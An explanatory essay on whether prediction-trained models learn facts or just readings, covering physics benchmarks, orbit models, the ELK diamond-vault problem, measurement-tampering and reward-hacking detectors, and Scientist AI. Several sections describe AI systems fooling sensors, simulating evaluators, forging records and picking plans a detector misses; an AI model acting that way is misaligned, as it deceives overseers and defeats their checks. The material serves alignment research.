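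The results varied with the kind of event. In GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA detected objects that stayed up without support in 98% of pairs, compared with 58% for untrained networks. It was no better than untrained networks on collisions or on solid objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself to understand them. The type of video mattered more than the amount. Training on 128 hours of tutorials was enough for over 70% accuracy on every property tested in IntPhys, while training on a dataset of short clips focused on motion gave accuracy close to chance.

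The scores also depend on the test settings. For each model and property, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that gave the best result. *Time-JEPA* (2026) instead used one fixed setting for all of GRASP, and the original V-JEPA scored 50.7%, which is essentially chance. Further training on video raised this to 55.6%, and further training on both video and physical time series raised it to 57.8%. On whether hidden objects continue to exist, the three scores were 56.5%, 65.9% and 70.1%. Adding the time series to video training therefore improved these scores slightly.

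Researchers have tested Meta's successor model, V-JEPA 2, on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (November 2026) used probes to read information from the model's internal description. The probes identified which of four appearances a scene had about 98% of the time, but told possible from impossible events only about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. According to the paper, the two scores don't share a scale, and a probe doesn't test whether the model's own prediction error rises at an impossible event.

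Models that generate video rather than describe it don't do clearly better. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) probed three video generators and four video encoders on IntPhys 2, and all scored between roughly 55% and 68%. Probes on the compressed video that the generators receive as input stayed at chance, so the generators' networks had computed the information the probes found in them. But generators don't always use this information. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) cites findings that even strong ones make mistakes about gravity, hidden objects, and cause and effect. It also warns that AI judges overrate clips that merely look plausible.

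Researchers are still working out how to test all this. *PhysQ2QBench* (2026) cites at least five other physics benchmarks for video models from the same year. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) distinguishes following an object from retaining it once it is out of sight, and tests whether general video models learn retention on their own. An opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), questions whether visual data is enough. Editing also introduces a systematic fault into online video by making objects vanish from one shot to the next, so a model that predicts edited video well has to learn about cuts as well as objects.

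### A model that predicts orbits without learning gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planets whose recorded positions were exact except for rounding. Noisy or incomplete data therefore could not explain any failures by the model, as it might for video models that perform poorly.

In one study, researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. They recorded the positions at regular intervals and rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, which the model treated like words. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error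 from assuming the planet would not move.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applies far beyond planets:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their model resembled Kepler or Newton.

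The researchers reasoned that many rules fit a small set of examples, so the rule a model learns from them reveals what it had already learned. They made 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' answers for new orbits. A model that relied on Newton's quantities would give similar answers for two orbits in nearly the same physical state. Instead, the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

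Next, they trained the model to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated this with the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that matched the model's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was

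$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which doesn't even include distance. As a check, they gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. The formula search then recovered Newton's law all five times.

That check was easier than the model's task, because a planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier star. The model therefore couldn't infer the planet's mass from the positions, even if it had learned the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two force values from each test orbit in the training data, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move and the masses can be inferred from their paths. The search again found a nonsensical formula, $F \propto m_1/e^r$.

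Three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did little better in a small test. Vafa and colleagues gave them a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, even though Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training text.

A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such models instead learn what they need to predict the next step. Models trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong, but the reconstructed board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The training on move lists had rewarded only the distinctions that affect the next move.

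### Why the orbit model failed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the rounding. The model began with 7,000 unrelated codes for each coordinate and had to learn which ones were neighbours. They found that the published model had learned this only roughly, which made it hard to calculate distances. They replaced the codes with ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs to teach the model to recover from its own small errors. The new model predicted orbits well, but it still used Kepler's approach of describing the orbit as an ellipse. Probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well.

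The force became almost perfectly readable only when they restricted the model to the two latest positions. This makes sense mathematically. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{next}} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{before}} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}}}{|\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}}|^3},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the planet's position relative to the star and $M$ is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so the model has to calculate the pull. Liu and colleagues made this easier by using the same star mass throughout. In Vafa and colleagues' data the mass varied, and two positions would not have revealed it.

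The ellipse-fitting version made more accurate long-range predictions, because using many past positions reduces the effect of small errors. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour it, so the researchers had to impose the restriction that led to Newton's law. The two versions should differ most in new situations. If a second star passed nearby, the planet would leave its ellipse and a model that only continued ellipses would be wrong, while a model that calculated forces could add the new star's pull if it had a way to take the star into account. Physics-based forecasts have an advantage in record-breaking weather for a similar reason.

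### Do vision and language models converge?

If models trained on very different data arrived at the same internal description, that description might reflect the world rather than the data. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models are converging in this way, and called the idea the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, images and text are both projections of one underlying reality, and models approach a common description of it as they improve.

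A typical test uses pictures with captions. A vision model processes the pictures, a language model processes the captions, and researchers check whether the two models represent the same items as similar. For example, if there are 1,000 items, each model might list the ten closest to a red car. The lists from two unrelated models would overlap by about 1% by chance, so a 20% overlap would show substantial agreement, even though most of the entries would differ.

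*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) is more critical, finding that newer language models no longer become steadily more similar to vision models as they improve. In one example, a vision model matches a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption to another caption that names the same make, whatever the pose.

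*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend does continue in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models still resembled each other much less than two models of the same kind did. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the gap is still shrinking. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) adds that most of the evidence is coarse, and that models agree less when descriptions share a general meaning but differ in detail.

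Some of the similarity between models may have causes other than the world behind their data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using a score on which 1 means their descriptions are the same apart from rotation and scale. Trained models scored 0.612 and untrained models scored 0.864, so much of the resemblance between language models could come from their shared design. Gröger and colleagues, as reported in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), argue that chance correlations may also account for part of the apparent convergence.

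Even if models trained on photographs and models trained on text really do converge on the same description of the world, that would not prove the description is accurate, because photographs and text can share a bias. For example, people may photograph and write about rivers mostly when they flood.

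## Why predicting a reading differs from predicting a fact

A sensor-trained model learns to predict what its sensors will show. More data can make those predictions as accurate as possible, but the readings may still not match the facts. A better instrument doesn't always help either, because even a flawless camera pointed at a photograph of a room records the photograph rather than the room.

### A jammed wind gauge

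Suppose a wind gauge jams at zero on 5% of days, whatever the weather, and 10% of days are truly calm. The gauge reads zero on every jammed day and on the calm days among the rest, so

$$P(\text{zero}) = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.145.$$

A perfect predictor with no other information gives a zero reading a probability of 14.5%, and any other figure would have a higher average loss. But only 10% of days are calm, so

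$$P(\text{calm} \mid \text{zero}) = \frac{0.10}{0.145} = 0.69.$$

The wind is blowing on the other 31% of the days when the gauge reads zero. A gauge that never jams, in a place where 14.5% of days are calm, would read zero equally often. The frequency of zeros therefore can't be used to tell the two places apart, just as a thermometer's readings can't be used to work out its offset.

The order of the readings contains more information. Suppose a jam lasts into the next day 90% of the time, while calm days come at random. After three zeros in a row, there is a 97% chance that the gauge is jammed, and a perfect predictor gives another zero a probability of 88%. A model that did not account for lasting jams would still give 14.5%, so training favours a model that keeps track of them in some form. The jam is a *latent variable*, a fact that nobody records directly and that a model has to infer.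 But the model still outputs only the probability of the next reading, which does not show that the wind is blowing on the last day of 87% of such runs.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a case in which this gap could do serious harm. An AI system controls a vault that holds a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the predicted footage instead. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to them and carries it out.

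One plan might keep the thief out, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. Both lead to the same predicted footage, so the people judging the footage can't tell the plans apart.

The problem is milder in passive forecasting. A wind forecast doesn't affect the gauge, so the gauge jams as often as it always has, and anyone who knows that rate can convert the probability of a zero reading into the probability of a calm day. But choosing actions by their predicted readings changes how often the readings mislead. If 1% of the available plans fool the camera, a plan picked at random has a 1% chance of doing so. But if the best plan that doesn't fool the camera has a 95% chance of producing a reassuring picture, and the best plan that does has a 99% chance, a search for the highest chance of a reassuring picture will always pick the camera-fooling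 plan. Officials who blocked the inlets of air monitors had a similar incentive, because others judged them by the readings. With a search, this can happen without anyone intending to deceive, and a more accurate predictor would only make the search better at finding such plans.

Hubinger and colleagues agree that planning with such a predictor would be dangerous, but point out that planning is only one of its uses. A model that only predicts camera footage could still be valuable, but its users would have to phrase their questions in terms of observations. They could ask what would follow if the camera showed a diamond, but not if the vault contained one.

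Christiano and colleagues want to get the missing fact from the predictor itself. To predict footage of a fake diamond correctly, the predictor must in some way have taken the fake into account, so its internal numbers should contain that information. They call the problem of getting a model to report such information *eliciting latent knowledge*.

The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal numbers to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases they can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the vault into an answer. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage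 and the plan, and gives that answer.

When people label all the simple cases correctly, the two reporters give the same answers on them and have the same loss. They differ only when a plan fools people, which is when the answer matters most. If people mislabel even a few of the simple cases, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

### The impossibility theorem

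Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) express the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent a situation as a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. The diagram includes the AI's answer and the reward it receives in training.

The main example is an AI weather reporter that answers questions about the weather using a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The station doesn't measure sunshine, so the developers have no record to check answers about sunshine against. The AI may still be able to infer sunshine from its effects on the other measurements.

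Later, the station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, and the AI receives this information. If the AI is rewarded for agreeing with a second station, a capable enough AI stops repeating the faulty reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements and the usual weather. If it is rewarded for matching its own station's report, "no wind" is still the best answer.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it matches the facts, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's model of the world. An honest answer can be false because the information is poor. After a single zero from the jamming gauge described above, the honest answer is "calm", which is false 31% of the time. An honest answer can also be false because the model of the world is wrong, as in their example of a football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen took bribes and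 overrules a correct call. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable AI with enough information to settle the question. In that case, rewarding true answers should encourage honest ones, as long as the developers can recognise a true answer.

The difficulty is that evaluators can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues use the term *evaluation simulator* for an AI that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. For example, the honest answer after three zeros in a row is "windy", but an evaluator who trusts the gauge marks "calm" as correct, so the AI earns more reward by answering "calm".

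Random mistakes are less harmful, as with doctors' labels, because the true answer still earns the reward most often. Answering honestly can therefore still earn a model the most reward.

The impossibility theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator then behave identically throughout training. A training method that depends only on behaviour can't distinguish them, so it can't guarantee an honest AI.

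The theorem doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It assumes that the training method doesn't favour any AI over others that perform equally well, whereas real training may produce some kinds of network more often than others with the same loss. Christiano and colleagues likewise wrote that it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a possible source of feedback.

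They also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. An AI's internal description might have nothing that corresponds to "calm", which would make it unclear what counts as an honest answer about calm days. ARC regards translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems that only answer questions, such as the proposed Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest separating facts from people's claims in Scientist AI's training data (*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, 2026).

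### More sensors, and disagreement between them

Extra sensors help if they fail independently. Suppose a second wind gauge also jams on 5% of days, independently of the first. Both gauges read zero on every calm day. They also both read zero on windy days when both are jammed, which make up $0.9 \times 0.05^2 = 0.2\%$ of all days. With two gauges, 98% of double zeros occur on calm days, compared with 69% of zeros from one gauge. With three gauges, 99.9% of triple zeros do.

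Shared failures limit this improvement. If ice jams every gauge on 2.5% of days, then on at least $0.9 \times 0.025 = 2.25\%$ of all days, the wind is blowing but every gauge reads zero. At most $0.10/0.1225 = 82\%$ of all-zero days are then calm, however many gauges there are.

A plan that tampers with every sensor in the vault would cause a shared failure of this kind. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all. They also think it's dangerous for the diamond's owners to keep adding sensors to protect it from their own security system.

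When sensors disagree, someone has to work out whether an instrument has failed or something unusual has happened. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) distinguishes the two using the fact that a real change affects other things, while a faulty reading doesn't. For example, a nearby wind farm produces less power if the wind drops, but not if only the wind gauge fails. The method takes a diagram of causes and effects and looks for the explanation that requires the fewest separate faults.

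In a test on 5,000 New York taxi trips, one record showed a distance of 9.4 miles for a trip that lasted 12 seconds, ended almost where it began and cost $2.50. Everything except the distance fitted a very short trip, so the method classified the distance as a measurement error. Another trip cost $52 for 1.8 miles. The tip and total matched that fare, so the method classified it as a real departure from normal pricing. This classification was correct, because trips to or from Kennedy airport had a flat fare of $52.

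Suhr and colleagues show that this approach can't work for a quantity with no recorded effects, even with unlimited data. If no other instrument records anything that the wind influences, a jammed gauge and a real calm can look the same. The method also assumes that a reading has no effects of its own. If an automatic controller shuts down the wind farm whenever the gauge reads zero, the power falls whether or not the wind has dropped, and the power data no longer help to identify the fault.

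### Looking for tampering inside a model

Tampering with several sensors can leave traces when it only partly works. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of fooling each of three sensors, independently. It fools all three 51% of the time and none 1% of the time, so the sensors disagree the remaining 48% of the time. A detector could learn what tampering looks like from those cases, then look for the same signs when all the sensors agree.

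*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea and several others. It introduced four datasets, each with a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. The detectors had to separate real successes from fake ones that produced the same good measurements, without access to the true answers for the untrusted part.

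The diamond dataset consists of short computer programs. Each creates a simulated vault containing a diamond, runs code for a protector and a robber, and then measures the vault's maximum shine and hardness and checks whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber's code removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code fakes the shine and the description.

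Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then fitted probes to its internal activations. One probe learned to distinguish cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases. They then used this probe to look for tampering in cases where every measurement was good.

| Dataset | Measurements | A fake success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Shine, hardness and printed description | Code fakes all three | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
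| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Three checks by an auditor | The AI forges a bank website and transaction records | The probe for conflicting measurements did best, but was far from perfect |
| Rules for editing text | Three properties of the edited text | Other rules add similar properties | The same probe beat the baselines, but was well below the ceiling |
| Computer functions | Test results | A wrong function passes every test | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

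The ceiling is the performance of a detector trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close the best techniques came to this ceiling on the diamond programs. The function dataset is the closest to a problem developers already face. One of its examples is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

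The text and function datasets contain no cases where failed tampering leaves strong evidence, which may explain the weaker results. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the techniques or the datasets were the cause, and they say all four datasets are simpler than real tampering would be.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors that look for unusual internal activity without having seen examples of it. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names.

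A detector's score was the chance that it rated a random Bob-like case as more unusual than a random Alice-like one, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector, which learned what to look for from unlabeled test questions, averaged 94% on Mistral 7B and 79% on Llama 3.1 8B. On non-arithmetic tasks, the average scores for Llama were all below 80%, and many were near chance. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Using many names instead of one per group usually made detection harder, which suggests that earlier detectors partly recognised the name.

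Some newer methods look for *reward hacking*, in which an AI scores well on a test without doing the intended task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes separate probes for whether a model judges a solution correct and what result it expects from the automatic test. This is the same distinction as between the wind and the gauge's reading. But the probes' labels come from the model's own answers to direct questions, so if those answers are dishonest, a probe could learn to reproduce them.

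*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) also has a problem with its reference values. In models trained on reward-hacking examples, its monitor had F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.96 across three model families. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which answers counted as reward hacking, so these scores measure agreement with its judgement.

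*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested whether language models could detect reward hacking by reading transcripts of what an AI did. The four strongest models with complete results were right 98% to 100% of the time on cases where an AI altered the code that computed its reward. But on two datasets of longer tasks, in which an AI used tools over many steps, their overall accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower than on the other datasets, and the share of reward hacking they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in length, subject and labeling, so the number of steps may not be the cause.

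Roger and colleagues didn't test what happens when an AI has an incentive to evade the detector, and a search for plans could create that incentive. Suppose 100 plans fool the cameras and a detector catches 95 of them. If the system rejects every flagged plan and picks the highest-scoring one left, it can still choose one of the five the detector missed.

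## Training on text as evidence of what people said

When a jammed wind gauge reads zero, "the wind is calm" may be false, but "the gauge read zero" is still true. The same distinction applies to text. A NASA page says the Guadalupe River rose 26 feet in 45 minutes at Hunt, which is false, but it is true that NASA published the claim. A developer who worries about human falsehoods can therefore still use text by recording "source S said X" instead of X and training a model to infer whether X is true.

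A record of this kind, called a *communication act*, contains what someone said, usually with a date and a place. The record is true as long as the attribution is correct, even if the claim is false. The hard part is determining which claims are credible, which the model has to do during training.

### Two kinds of record

The most detailed proposal for training in this way is Scientist AI, a design from LawZero. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched this non-profit in Montreal in June 2025, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In the first step, which Bengio and colleagues call *contextualization*, a program rewrites the training data so that the form of each record shows whether it is a communication act or a *factual observation*. A factual observation is a directly measured value, a program's output, or a proven statement.

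| Material | Kind of record | What the record states |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge data | Factual observation | The gauge at Hunt read 37.52 feet at 5:10 am |
| A program and its output | Factual observation | This program, given this input, printed this number |
| A computer-checked proof | Factual observation | The theorem holds |
| NASA's page on the flood | Communication act | NASA published the claim that the river rose 26 feet in 45 minutes at Hunt |
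| A greeting | Communication act | A named person said "Hello!" |

Most material goes into the second category, text treated as evidence of what people said. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) places claims in scientific papers there along with tweets. Attribution also works for sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Red is the best color," because it is still either true or false that a particular person said them.

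Bengio and colleagues illustrate the method with the Flat Earth Society, which stated in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The record is evidence only that the society made this claim. The model should give the claim itself a negligible probability, because it conflicts with most of the other data.

In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model, which matches the frequencies in its training text, would learn to repeat it. A model trained on contextualized data would learn more from each new copy about the people who write such things, but would not necessarily assign a higher probability to the Earth being flat.

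The definition of "factual" leaves some cases unclear. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although it is a conclusion from many measurements, and elsewhere they treat scientific theories as communication acts. Instrument readings are also hard to classify. "The oximeter displayed 94%" can be certain even when "the patient's oxygen saturation was 94%" is wrong by several points. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that scientific observations may need their own form, since a measurement can be noisy and an experimenter can cheat. If readings were recorded as "instrument I displayed Y", much as the design already records what people said, the model could learn to correct an instrument's systematic errors if other evidence revealed them.

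### What the model learns to output

The Scientist AI predictor takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$, and outputs a probability $Q(y \mid x)$ that the statement is true. Its training target is

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D),$$

where $D$ is the whole set of records and $P_0$ is the *prior*, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The right-hand side is the *Bayesian posterior*, which is what the prior becomes once the rules of probability have taken all the records into account. The prior favours explanations with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that reaches zero only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question.

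Even a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly could be wrong, because the data may be poor or the prior badly chosen. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports the posterior regardless of what its answer will cause. Training therefore never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers.

One rule connects what people said to what is true. Whenever a record states that someone claimed X, "X is true" must be among the hidden facts that the system uses to explain the record. A component called the Explainer proposes other hidden facts, such as the speaker's motives, and the predictor gives each one a probability. In its simplest form, the calculation is

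$$P(S \text{ says } X) = P(S \text{ says } X \mid X)\,P(X) + P(S \text{ says } X \mid \text{not } X)\,P(\text{not } X).$$

The system can't calculate the left-hand side without a value for $P(X)$, even if the data has no record of whether X is true. The same value has to fit every other record that depends on X. If the Flat Earth Society would publish its claim with 99% probability regardless of the Earth's shape, the claim's appearance is no evidence either way and doesn't change $P(X)$. A surveyor who would report a flat Earth only after measuring one would provide much stronger evidence.

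Bengio and colleagues assume that facts about the world will usually explain the records better than a catalogue of who said what. If a chemical is poisonous, for example, that one fact helps explain hospital records, warning labels and newspaper stories in several languages. They say developers need to test this assumption in any actual system.

Users could then ask either what someone would write next or whether X is true. The first question should get much the same answer as it would from an ordinary language model, and Bengio and colleagues describe how to recover next-word probabilities from the predictor. The second should give $P(X)$.

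The design also includes variables that represent which statements ended up in the data, so it could in principle correct for reporting bias. In the earlier example of news reports about a river, a model given the fact that reporters cover 90% of floods could infer 1,000 floods from 900 flood reports. But the reports don't contain the 90% figure, so the model would need something like a gauge record to estimate it.

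### Independent sources and copies

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1, and each source is four times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. With $k$ independent sources, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(X \mid \text{claims})}{P(\text{not } X \mid \text{claims})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 4^k.$$

Three independent sources raise the odds in favour of the claim from 1:9 to 64:9. If two of them copied the third, those two add no evidence, and the odds rise only to 4:9. A contrary instrument reading that is 20 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true divides the odds by 20.

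| Evidence for the claim | Probability | Probability after the contrary reading |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| One source and two copies of it | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Three independent sources | 0.88 | 0.26 |

A hundred copies would also leave the probability at 0.31, whereas a model that treated them as independent sources would assign the claim a probability close to 1. The model therefore has to infer who copied whom, as well as attribute each statement to its source.

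Usually it can't be sure. Suppose each source asserts the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and there is an even chance that the second and third sources just repeat the first. If the claim is true, all three assert it with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8^3 = 0.656.$$

If the claim is false, the same calculation gives 0.104. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.41, which is much closer to the figure for copies than to the one for independent sources, because independent sources agree less often than copies do, and so agreement is evidence of copying. Even a 10% chance of copying would lower the probability from 0.88 to 0.69.

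The dates and venues attached to communication acts should help a model judge whether sources are independent. If one page gives an odd figure in the morning and another repeats it in the same words that afternoon, the second page probably isn't independent evidence.

### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

The example above assumes that someone knows how reliable each source is. Statisticians can often estimate this even when they don't know any of the right answers. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this, which they applied to anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients. The method starts with a rough guess at each answer, such as the majority opinion, and estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their ratings with those guesses. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until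 the estimates stop changing much.

A simpler calculation shows why this can work. Suppose three sources answer many yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. They are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If $p_i$ is a source's accuracy and $d_i = 2p_i - 1$, two sources agree on a share $(1 + d_i d_j)/2$ of the questions. That gives agreement rates of 74% for the first and second sources, 66% for the first and third, and 62% for the second and third. Someone who sees only these rates can calculate the products $d_i d_j$ as 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and then find

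$$d_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(d_1 d_2)(d_1 d_3)}{d_2 d_3}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8,$$

which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%.

This calculation fails when one source copies another. If the second source copies all its answers from the first, the two always agree, and the formula gives both an accuracy of 100%. The independent third source then appears to be right 66% of the time instead of 70%.

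The square root in the formula could also be −0.8. Three sources that are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as the three above. Agreement alone can't show whether the sources are mostly right or mostly wrong. To tell which, someone has to assume that most sources do better than chance, or supply some answers from elsewhere.

Computer scientists later applied similar ideas to the web under the name *truth discovery*. In 2007 Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published TruthFinder, which rates websites by the probable truth of their claims and rates claims by the trustworthiness of the websites that make them. In 2009 Xin Luna Dong and colleagues added a way to detect copying. Two accurate websites will share many correct answers, but if they make the same unusual mistakes, one has probably copied the other. In 2015 Dong and colleagues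 at Google used 2.8 billion facts extracted from the web to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages.

These methods work on tables of competing answers to the same questions, which another program first has to extract from the text. The Scientist AI predictor is meant to weigh sources for any claim someone can put into words.

### Experiments with source labels

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Tianyu Gao and colleagues used web addresses as simple source labels, putting each page's address in front of its text for most of training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on standard tests as one trained in the usual way on about 50% more data. Adding "wikipedia.org" to a prompt also reduced harmful output, and adding an invented address that sounded like a quiz site improved answers to general knowledge questions.

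These results fit the earlier point that a model that can recognise a textbook should produce fewer myths when continuing one. But the label indicates only what kind of text to expect. If an encyclopedia contains a mistake, a model that has learned to continue encyclopedia articles would probably repeat it.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model learns which sources to trust. They gave language models further training on invented definitions, each marked with one of two meaningless tags. The definitions agreed with the other training examples only if they had the first tag. When the models were later given new definitions, they relied more on those with the first tag.

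No one had told the models which tag was reliable. However, "reliable" in this experiment meant agreeing with the rest of the training data. If most of the data share a falsehood, a model could learn in the same way to treat a source that repeats it as reliable. Neither study had a model give an explicit probability that a claim was true, which is the central step in Scientist AI.

### Deciding what counts as a fact

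Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization has to achieve but don't provide a finished program for it. Sorting billions of sentences by hand would be impractical. Bengio said in the 80,000 Hours interview that engineers can decide whether a whole database counts as verified instead of judging each statement in it. He also expects a small percentage of mistakes to make little difference.

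That is plausible if the mistakes are scattered, but labeling whole databases can make them systematic. For example, a database of air pollution in Chinese cities from before automatic monitoring might look like measurements. If an engineer labeled it as factual, thousands of figures that were too low would enter training as verified facts.

In the mathematical version of the design, such a mistake is also permanent, because every recorded observation counts as certainly true and no later evidence can lower its probability. Two conflicting records would be worse, because a model that had to treat both as true would have no consistent answer. For example, the two published figures for the 6:45 am river level at Kerrville can't both be right. If each record instead states which source gave the figure, both records are true. Bengio and colleagues recommend checking for suspicious observations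 and being more cautious where the data may contain errors.

Attackers could also exploit the labels. After the 2025 talk, an audience member asked what would stop someone from planting false "facts". Bengio replied that text from a website would enter the data only as a statement found on that website on a certain date, though developers would have to verify that it came from there. Planted text could still mislead the model about how many people believe something. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the design doesn't rule out attacks on the labeling program or on large parts of the training data.

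### Topics with few verified facts

Proofs and program outputs are plentiful, but few people want an AI model mainly to predict program outputs. The training data on politics, history or psychology would consist almost entirely of communication acts. The predictor might therefore learn what "true" means for theorems but fail to apply it to claims about people.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the verified facts don't have to cover these topics, because they are mainly meant to teach the model a way of expressing facts that users can later apply to other questions. The rule about explanations gives the model practice, because each time someone in the data makes a claim about politics, the model has to assign the claim a probability of being true that is consistent with its other beliefs.

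Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, could imagine this working well in psychology but could also imagine it "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that if it failed, the predictor would have low confidence and give probabilities far from 0 and 1. That failure would be fairly harmless, but another is possible. On topics without verified facts, the predictor could come to treat "X is true" as meaning something like "well-informed people say X". The two meanings would fit most of the data about equally well and differ mainly where well-informed people are wrong.

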